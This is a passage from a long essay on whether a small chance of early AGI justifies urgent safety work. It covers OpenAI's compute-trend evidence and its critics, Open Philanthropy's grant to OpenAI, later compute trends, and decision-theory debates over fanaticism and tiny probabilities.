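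Amodei called the destruction of humanity a "tail risk" that people should take seriously. He thought there might be a better than even chance that how to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. But he compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which people don't consider excessive just because the smoke turns out to be from a barbecue. He said that AGI would definitely come eventually, and his argument didn't depend on when.

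He also cited the shortage of researchers to recruit people. OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start. He told listeners he could either work on something 200 other people would work on or try to set a new direction.

In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Kaufman reports Amodei's view that safety work is more important the sooner AGI might come. Researchers are more likely to have learned how to give AI complicated goals if AGI takes a long time, but they may not have if it needs only larger versions of current systems, and the risk is then much higher. That extra risk comes largely from so few people having done the work, so multiplying the value of early work once for the risk and again for the shortage of researchers would count the shortage twice.

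In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, his September 2017 conclusion, Kaufman wrote that he wasn't convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority.

The next year, the EA Global talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018) raised a broader doubt. Electricity and the steam engine changed the world, but it's hard to see how someone working on them early could have steered what followed. This doubt applies to the later case at least as much as to the early one, so it doesn't change which is better to work on. But it lowers the value of working on either, and someone who finds it convincing might decide not to work on AI at all.

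### Too little time, or too much

An early date leaves less time to finish anything. The formula assumes that the problem could be small enough for a hundred researchers to have a real chance of solving it. If the problem will certainly take at least 1,000 researcher-years, a 101st researcher doesn't help if AGI comes early, and the shortage of people is then a reason to give up on that date. Amodei mentioned a related possibility, that nobody can solve some of the hardest safety problems until the last couple of years before AGI.

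Many useful projects are also slow. Toby Ord had written about this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which Cotton-Barratt built on. Early on, it makes sense to choose a direction, because large efforts are hard to redirect, and to build skills and attract people, because the benefits last. Direct work on the problem is often better left until people understand it better. This advice is good if AGI is decades away, but if it arrives in five years, the field will have spent its time recruiting people who never got to work on the problem directly.

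Ord returned to the question in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, and he gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so a one in five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. Ord had once thought there was no time to write another. The same reasoning applies to other slow projects, such as a five-year effort to train ten new researchers. The expected number trained in time is eight, and together they may still do far more than the person training them could do alone.

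Ord thought that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes raises the value of direct work today by more than the risk of being late lowers the value of slow work. After allowing for both effects, he guessed that if someone's best project takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best project about half the time.

Ord advised hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would warrant, but not all of it. He thought governments, academics and civil society were doing too little about early dates, while people already working on AI risk might be doing too much. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had worried about a shortage of work on early dates. By 2026 Ord suspected that specialists instead had too few projects that take five years or more, as the argument would lead us to expect once enough people had acted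 on it.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026) that July, Ord added that individuals can specialize in one time horizon as long as the field as a whole covers several. It would therefore be a mistake for everyone in the field to work only on early dates.

### What Open Philanthropy did

Karnofsky had complained in 2011 about donors who act on strings of guesses, and as head of Open Philanthropy he took some care in estimating the probability of early AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) is about "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is mostly a lower bar than AGI, because AI might transform the world by greatly speeding up science while still lacking many human abilities.

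He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over 20 years is about 5% over ten, and 1% is about 0.5%. At his lower bound, the argument has to rely on a small chance, but he thought it right to act on the 10%.

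The survey he found most useful supported the same conclusion, with its median respondent giving human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024. But he suspected that people had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long discussions with three friends in the field, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it would require decades of trial and error.

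Karnofsky also explained why this wasn't the Pascal's mugging he had objected to before. He wrote that being unable to prove a probability is very low doesn't show that it is reasonably high. His investigation could have led him to a lower figure but didn't. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. His standard was stricter than step 1 of the argument, which requires only that nobody can put the chance of AGI near zero.

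Holden Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. Later, when asked whether much of his case might follow from even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century, he said he wasn't sure it would, and that he thought the chance was really good. In 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, he still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, and about 50% by 2060.

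The grant to OpenAI was $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general funding and a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. In Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the funder said it expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than from the money. It gave several reasons for making the grant so much larger than its others in the field:

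- It was prepared to spend heavily for "a relatively small chance of very large impact."
- It thought its work on AI would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or less. In that case OpenAI would probably be extremely important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
- It found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it wanted to be in a good position to react.

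The "small chance" in the first reason is the chance that the spending makes a big difference, not the chance of early AGI. The second reason does depend on the early date, because a funder in 2017 could make a decent guess at which labs would matter if AGI came by 2030, but could hardly guess which would matter in 2060. This applies Cotton-Barratt's point about seeing the near future more clearly to organizations instead of research. It doesn't rely on few people having prepared for early AGI.

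Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. So Amodei had helped shape the forecast that made AI a priority, advised the funder, and worked for the lab that received the money. The forecast and the choice of OpenAI were therefore not independent judgments, though this does not make the forecast wrong. Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2016 that his advisers were friends and not a representative sample.

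Some readers doubted Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding OpenAI. One commenter on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) considered whether the money was really for a good safety program that OpenAI's internal politics made hard to fund. The commenter would have welcomed that, but said it would make Open Philanthropy's explanation a gross misrepresentation.

It is hard to establish what the board seat achieved. According to a comment in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. According to another account in the discussion, Altman was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but just as comfortable with it staying out. If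 so, OpenAI would have gone ahead without the $30 million, and the case for the grant depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky changed as a board member.

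## The evidence OpenAI offered for early AGI, 2018 to 2019

When OpenAI's founders launched the lab, they told the public that human-level AI was hard to predict but gave no evidence that it might come early. In May 2018 the lab published some in *AI and Compute*, a short analysis of how much computing power went into the largest AI projects. Dario Amodei wrote it with Danny Hernandez, a forecasting specialist, and four colleagues, including Brockman and Sutskever. Within six months Brockman had cited the result when telling Congress that nobody could confidently rule out early AGI, and Sutskever had used it to argue that early AGI was a serious possibility.

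### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The count starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that Sutskever helped build and that convinced many researchers to take neural networks seriously. Passing one image through it takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition, so 1.5 billion operations. During training the computer also works backward through the network to adjust it, which brings the total to three times as much. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so training it took

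0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI checked this estimate against the hardware. Two graphics processors, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflops (10¹⁵ operations a second), trained AlexNet for about 5.5 days. If they averaged a third of their top speed, the total is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0057 petaflops-days. Few of the other estimates can be this neat, and OpenAI aimed only to get within a factor of two or three.

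The count ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. It took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). Dividing that by AlexNet's figure gives the 300,000-fold increase that made the analysis famous, or 18 doublings in a little over five years, one every 3.4 months. (Brockman and Carey both used 3.5 months in 2018.) OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. At that pace, compute would have grown about sixfold over the same period.

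Better chips explain a small part of the increase. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was plenty of room to grow. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

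OpenAI wrote that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, but it also listed recent results that had needed very little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used, so anyone looking only at the largest training runs of 2017 would have missed the transformer.

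The analysis ends with a call for action based on the trend. OpenAI wrote that "even the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. This is the five-step argument with most of the steps left out. OpenAI didn't say how large a potential counts as reasonable, or why work done in 2018 would help. In the next paragraph, OpenAI invited readers to apply for jobs as machine learning researchers, policy researchers or infrastructure engineers, and at least some of those jobs would have involved making the training runs bigger.

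### "We can't confidently rule it out"

On June 26, 2018, Brockman testified before two House subcommittees. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, opened it by saying that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, thought AGI was unlikely for decades, "if at all."

Brockman expected compute to keep growing at the same rate for five more years, using only hardware people already knew how to make. He compared this growth to improving a phone battery that lasts a day. If the battery improved as much as compute had since 2012, it would last 800 years, and after five more years of such growth it would last 100 million years. According to the House Science Committee transcript *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said nobody knew whether that much compute, along with better algorithms, would be enough for AGI,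 but "we can't confidently rule it out."

His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more balanced. He wrote that, given how fast the field was moving, "it seems unwise to be too confident in either direction," at least until there was more evidence. He also wrote that OpenAI worked on the challenges of AGI because they were neglected and might arrive sooner than most people believed. These two reasons are close to steps 4 and 1 of the argument.

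Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Brockman said that too much of the debate came from emotion or intuition, and that while hardware was improving so fast, "we're in a fog." Persons replied that many experts were mildly skeptical, and that it's hard to imitate human intelligence when nobody has really defined it.

The two witnesses may have disagreed less than Lipinski thought. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within ten years can truthfully say both that it is unlikely and that it can't be ruled out. Neither witness gave a probability, and Brockman's phrase could describe a chance of 1% or 30%.

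But Brockman asked governments only to measure progress in AI and to lay some groundwork for international coordination, starting with shared measurements. He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution." Measuring progress costs little and is worth doing even if the chance of early AGI is well below 1%. His weak premise was therefore enough to justify what he asked for, though it would have been a much poorer justification for spending billions.

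### Why experts' doubt is weak evidence

Persons was reporting what many experts thought, and Congress had good reason to listen. But eight months earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that such doubt is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even as they began to cough. Each person looked calm while checking whether the others were worried. Yudkowsky thought that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and that alarms work because they make it socially acceptable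 to leave. He expected no such alarm for AGI. He thought every sign would be open to dispute, and that people who waited until it was acceptable to worry would wait until it was too late.

Much of the essay is about why experts say "decades." Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility in 1939, and he ran the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky argues that experts who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it," which they can feel fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it. Experts also judge difficulty by how hard the problem is with today's tools, though in machine learning a graduate student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. And when a breakthrough comes depends on what the best-informed people know,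 while most experts have only average knowledge.

He had tried this out on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then got 50 or 60% of them right. Within months a new system got about 70%, so the second prediction no longer looked very safe, although it hadn't failed.

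Some invented numbers show how much the experts' doubt should count. Suppose you give AGI a 10% chance within ten years, before asking anyone. If most experts would say "decades" in 95% of the cases where AGI really is further off, and in 80% of the cases where it isn't, then hearing them say it lowers your estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 8.6%.

If experts were good at foreseeing AGI, and would say "decades" in only 20% of the cases where it was near, your estimate would fall to 2.3%. Yudkowsky's historical examples suggest that the first case is closer to the truth, but he chose them because the inventions arrived early. To know how often experts miss a breakthrough, we would also need the many cases where they said "decades" and were right, and he admits that such experts existed.

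A commenter on the essay made a different objection, arguing that being surprised doesn't show that you forecast badly. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game.

That is a good defense of the experts, but it doesn't justify ignoring early AGI. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, but the chance that it arrives within ten years is 18%. An expert who gives "fifty years" as an average of this kind has accepted step 1.

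Yudkowsky's essay removes a reason for confidence that AGI is far off, but gives little reason to think it is close. He wrote that nobody, including him, could predict when it would arrive. OpenAI therefore needed its own evidence to claim more than that early AGI couldn't be ruled out.

### "A serious possibility"

Sutskever went further than Brockman at the AI Frontiers Conference in November 2018. OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress, he said, and had concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." He didn't promise that it would come. Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a report on the talk, gives his evidence:

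- The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing images, fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016.
- Scores on a test of English-to-French translation rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018.
- AI could generate realistic images.
- AI could beat professional players at Go and Dota 2. (The notice for Brockman's *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018), a keynote two months earlier, said more modestly that OpenAI's systems were holding their own against Dota professionals.)
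- Training compute had grown 300,000-fold.

He said deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers." Researchers were still working on robustness, reasoning, abstraction and learning without labeled data. The last of these had also been on the list of unsolved problems he sent Musk in 2016, so at least one problem had gone unsolved for almost three years.

This argument relies on a track record. Neural networks have done things people said they would never do, so they may well do the rest. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning, thought the remaining problems were of a different kind. He wanted researchers to treat deep learning as "one tool among many" and to learn more from the human mind. The track record can't settle whether he was right, because it includes only problems that networks have already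 solved. But it is decent evidence against being 99% sure that they won't solve the others, which is enough for the argument that a small chance of early AGI justifies urgent work.

Putting the compute figure next to the test scores also makes them look more closely connected than they were. By OpenAI's own count, training the 2015 image network ResNet took 0.117 petaflop/s-days, only about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet, while the 300,000-fold increase was for a system that played Go.

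Between June and November, OpenAI moved from admitting ignorance to making a claim about likelihood, though its main evidence was still the compute trend and it still gave no number. Synced's reporter took one from a remark by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who thought that with so much at risk, "even a fairly small possibility (say, 3%)" was reason enough to study the danger. Müller states the small-chance argument plainly, but he attached no date to the 3%, and he was defending research on the risk rather than the building of AGI.

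### The same data as a reason for later AGI

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute saw problems with relying on the compute trend. Ben Garfinkel made the more surprising objection in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. People already knew roughly how much progress AI had made since 2012, so if compute had grown far faster than they thought, each doubling of compute had produced less progress than they thought. And if the growth couldn't last, progress would soon slow down.

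Suppose, in invented units, that AI advanced 5 points in the five years after 2012 and needs 10 more to reach AGI. At that rate, AGI is ten years away. But those 5 points took 18 doublings of compute. If the rapid growth in spending lasts another five years, it will produce another 18 doublings and 5 more points. If compute then returns to doubling every two years, as it did before 2012, the 18 doublings needed for the last 5 points will take 36 years, putting AGI 41 years away instead of ten.

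Garfinkel thought this was the normal way to read such data. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while finding new drugs at a steady rate, and nobody in the industry treats the growing budget as good news. He allowed that AI could be different if someone could estimate how much computing the human brain does, show that AI will reach that amount before the growth stops, and argue that reaching it is nearly enough for AGI. The new data would then bring the expected date of AGI forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. But he found it very hard to make all three parts of this argument convincing.

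*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, frames the disagreement with the equation capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is higher than we thought, either capability is also higher or our algorithms are worse. Garfinkel assumed that we know capability well, so he lowered his estimate of the algorithms. The reply mostly accepts this, but points out that nobody can say exactly how capable AI systems are, or how far they are from human level. It compares the computing power of the best systems to a blackbird's, and adds that going from blackbird to human might look far more impressive than getting to blackbird did.

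Whether the data should move a forecast of AGI earlier or later depends on how the forecast was made. Someone who extrapolated from recent AI results without knowing how much compute they used should move it later, as a commenter on the reply said of people who forecast the way he did. The forecast should move earlier for someone who expected AGI roughly when computers match the brain. Sutskever was closer to this second group, since he had told Musk in 2017 that the ideas were old and had only needed hardware.

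Hernandez himself called the result "a modest update towards more progress" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said there was no definitive case either way, because so much depends on what you believed before. He also had a new result that helps answer Garfinkel. By rerunning old experiments with newer methods, he found that researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 25 times less compute than in 2012. In translation, efficiency had improved 60-fold in three years. Algorithms were improving quickly, and that part of progress doesn't stop when the money runs out.

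### The price of the trend

Ryan Carey, also at Oxford, calculated when training runs would become too expensive for compute to keep growing at this rate. If compute grows tenfold a year and chips get no cheaper, the cost of the largest training run rises from $5 million in 2018 to $500 billion in 2023. But Carey expected the price of a given amount of compute to fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and he estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The table shows what the largest training run would cost on Carey's assumptions.

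| Years after 2018 | Chips get no cheaper | Tenfold cheaper every 12 years | Tenfold cheaper every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $83 million | $56 million |
| 2 | $1 billion | $680 million | $320 million |
| 3 | $10 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 4 | $100 billion | $46 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | $1 trillion | $380 billion | $56 billion |
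| 6 | $10 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $320 billion |

Carey set the spending ceiling at $200 billion, 1% of the American economy and about the share he thought the Manhattan Project had taken. (Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives lower peaks, 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for the Apollo program.) The trend would reach that ceiling in five or six years. Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, and a company willing to put all of that into one experiment could keep up with the trend for only about four years. Brockman had forecast to Congress that the trend would continue for five more years on proven hardware, which Carey called "a bold prediction." A thousandfold improvement from specialized chips would extend the trend by another three or four years. For it to last beyond about a decade, the economy would have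 to grow tenfold a year.

He then asked what the trend might reach before it stopped. The estimates he used for simulating a human brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, with a median of 10¹⁸. Running the median simulation for eighteen years, as long as a person takes to grow up, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about 3.5 years. On the lowest estimates, AI had already passed the amount needed, and on the highest, the trend would stop just short of it even if it lasted a decade. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 300 years' worth of Go games to become superhuman, and if general intelligence takes as much practice, the trend would need another 14 months. Repeating the evolution of the brain would remain out of reach for decades.

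Even Carey's middle estimate depends on somebody finding an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. As a simpler test, he suggested asking whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero is to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than that should expect it to be more than six years away.

His calculation is a problem for Brockman, but it doesn't count against working on early AGI. If compute is going to grow quickly for a few years and then slow sharply, it will pass more of the possible thresholds for AGI in those few years than in the decades that follow. AGI would then be unusually likely in the near future compared with the period just after it, and that is the situation in which Cotton-Barratt's reasoning supports putting extra effort into the early case.

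### Microsoft's billion

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said the two companies would develop a computing platform "which will scale to AGI," and that its research needed a lot of money for computing power. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies."

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out how odd this was for a lab that had started as a stand against giant corporations. *AI and Compute* helps explain it. If AGI comes from ever larger training runs, evidence that it might come early is also evidence that it will be expensive, and a lab that relies on donations can't afford those runs. By Carey's calculation, even $1 billion would keep up with the trend for only two or three years.

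Microsoft had reasons to invest in OpenAI even if it put the chance of AGI within ten years at zero. Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, described the deal as winning a prominent customer for Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft would also get first claim on whatever OpenAI could sell on the way to AGI.

OpenAI's leaders stood to gain if their evidence persuaded people, since they were recruiting and trying to raise money throughout this period. But they published their calculations, so critics like Garfinkel and Carey could use the same numbers to argue against them.

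### What compute did next

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. GPT-3, the largest model of its day, came out in May 2020. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train it, only about twice as many as for AlphaGo Zero. If the number had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have been more than 500 times AlphaGo Zero's.

Brockman's forecast was no more accurate. Based on his battery comparison, he expected training compute to grow about 125,000-fold between 2018 and 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 125 times AlphaGo Zero's total, so his forecast was about a thousand times too high.

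One reason is that the graph ended with AlphaGo Zero, an atypical system. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, treats it and a sister program as outliers because they used most of their compute to play practice games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward. Even without them, growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed around 2018, to roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI tentatively explains that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed to build dedicated clusters.

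Carey was therefore right that the trend couldn't last, though it ended long before anyone ran out of money. Garfinkel was right about the slowdown too. But he had also said we should expect to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then, and GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came afterward, using a small fraction of the compute Brockman had promised. Each doubling of compute produced more progress than Garfinkel's reading of the data suggested, partly because algorithms kept improving. OpenAI's compute forecast was badly wrong, but its conclusion that people should take early AGI seriously has held up much better.

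Fivefold growth a year is still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute behind the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020 and grown about 10,000-fold in all, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Carey's eighteen years of simulated brain come to 5.7 × 10²⁶, so AI had practically reached his middle estimate, several years later than the old trend would have. (He never said that reaching it would be enough.)

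Companies now spend sums that Carey thought only just possible. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These budgets also pay for serving customers, so they aren't the price of one experiment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if recent growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain $200 billion worth of hardware, which would match Carey's ceiling for a government about six years later than he calculated.

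Growth may slow again before then. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. The top labs have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of those chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

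## Whether small probabilities should count in full

Someone who gives early AGI a 1% chance still has to decide how much a 1% chance should count. The five-step argument counts it in full, as in an expected value calculation. Many people would take a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one for certain. Fewer would give up the one certain life for a one in a trillion chance of saving 100 trillion, even though the expected value of that bet is ten times that of the first.

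*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism in decision theory as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than having the good for certain.

His example is a donor with $2,000, who could save one life for certain by buying malaria nets. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a kind of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

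If the argument about AGI needs fanaticism, many people will reject it for that reason alone.

### Fifty thousand trades

It's hard to avoid fanaticism without giving up something else that seems obvious. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a chain of small trades. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years and otherwise nothing. That looks like a great deal, so you accept. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. The table shows the cumulative effect of the trades.

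| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 20,713 | 10²⁰⁷¹³ | 1 in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades you die that night, almost certainly. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet you have swapped a sure year of life for practically nothing. Beckstead and Thomas see three possible responses:

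- **Recklessness:** the last ticket really is better than the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** one of the trades was a mistake. At some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

These three responses are the only ones. If a bigger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, then a series of trades, each for a better ticket, can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. By transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final ticket is better than the first. Giving up transitivity can lose you money. If you'd pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get your first ticket back, the devil can repeat the cycle until you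 have no money left.

Timidity has an implausible consequence in a less exotic case, although it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers an upgrade that saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The upgraded machine is surely better. The next upgrade saves 100,000, or 998 in a malfunction. After 1,000 upgrades the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions, and the chance that it saves anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. In some case like this, a timid person has to say that the final machine is no better than the original, even though each upgrade saved ten times as many people when it worked and only one fewer in a rare malfunction.

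The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how good things can be. The value of helping people then depends on how close total value already is to the limit. If enough happy people once lived in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. A limit can also favor strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was wonderful too. A policy that helps everyone alive there adds little, because the total is almost certainly near the limit already. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if some conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true, could count for more.

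Recklessness has its own problems, since it requires preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, yet devote nearly all their resources to looking for it instead of building an excellent finite society. Being unsure about recklessness may not be enough to avoid it. If you give a reckless theory even a little credence, and weigh moral theories against each other by expected utility, you end up acting recklessly.

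The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replied to this paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it fails, as it does when values are huge. This reply leaves open where the theory fails, but a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives doesn't look like such a case, since governments and insurers deal with 1% chances all the time. Even a timid person has reason to ignore that chance only if their limit is so low that losing 8 billion people is hardly worse than losing a few million.

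### Wilkinson's defense

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because it follows from maximizing expected value. Wilkinson argues for it from weaker assumptions, and first questions how far we should trust the intuition that tiny chances don't matter. In one study, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

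These studies bear more directly on AGI than on positronium, because the argument about AGI concerns chances of about 1%. Someone who dismisses a 1% chance of AGI within ten years may be making the same mistake as the people who wouldn't buy insurance. The studies are weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because it could be reasonable to ignore a chance that small even if it is a mistake to ignore 1%.

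His next argument is a dilemma. Suppose you think a one in a trillion chance of saving people, however many, never beats saving 1,000 for certain. If such a chance could still beat saving one person for certain, your ranking changes when you multiply all the numbers of people by 1,000, even though the choice has the same structure and each life matters as much as before. If it couldn't, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where the tiniest benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

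The strangest argument for taking long shots at vast prizes involves the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know rather little. Suppose you judge an act by the total value of the world it leads to, including its past, and you are extremely unsure how well life went in that civilization. Wilkinson shows that if your uncertainty is wide enough, a long shot at a vast prize is more likely than adding one life for certain to bring the world's total up to any level you name. When the total is so uncertain, adding one life barely changes the chance of reaching a given level, and the long shot raises that chance a little more, which makes the long shot very hard to reject.

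But suppose you could spend years digging and find out exactly how well life went. If you reject fanaticism, you would then choose the certain life whatever you had found, because your uncertainty would be gone. So you must prefer the long shot today while knowing that any discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Someone who cares about the difference their act makes, and not about the total value of the universe, can avoid this objection by ignoring the value of what happened in the Indus Valley, though that view has problems of its own. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, also argues that two of the three principles behind the objection imply that fanaticism is false without the third, which is that adding the same fixed value to every outcome should never change which option is better.

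### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends the main rival view, that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and others have since suggested how small a probability must be to be ignored. Kosonen collects three of these suggestions.

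| Who | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man is to die within a day at 47 than at 37, which keeps nobody awake |
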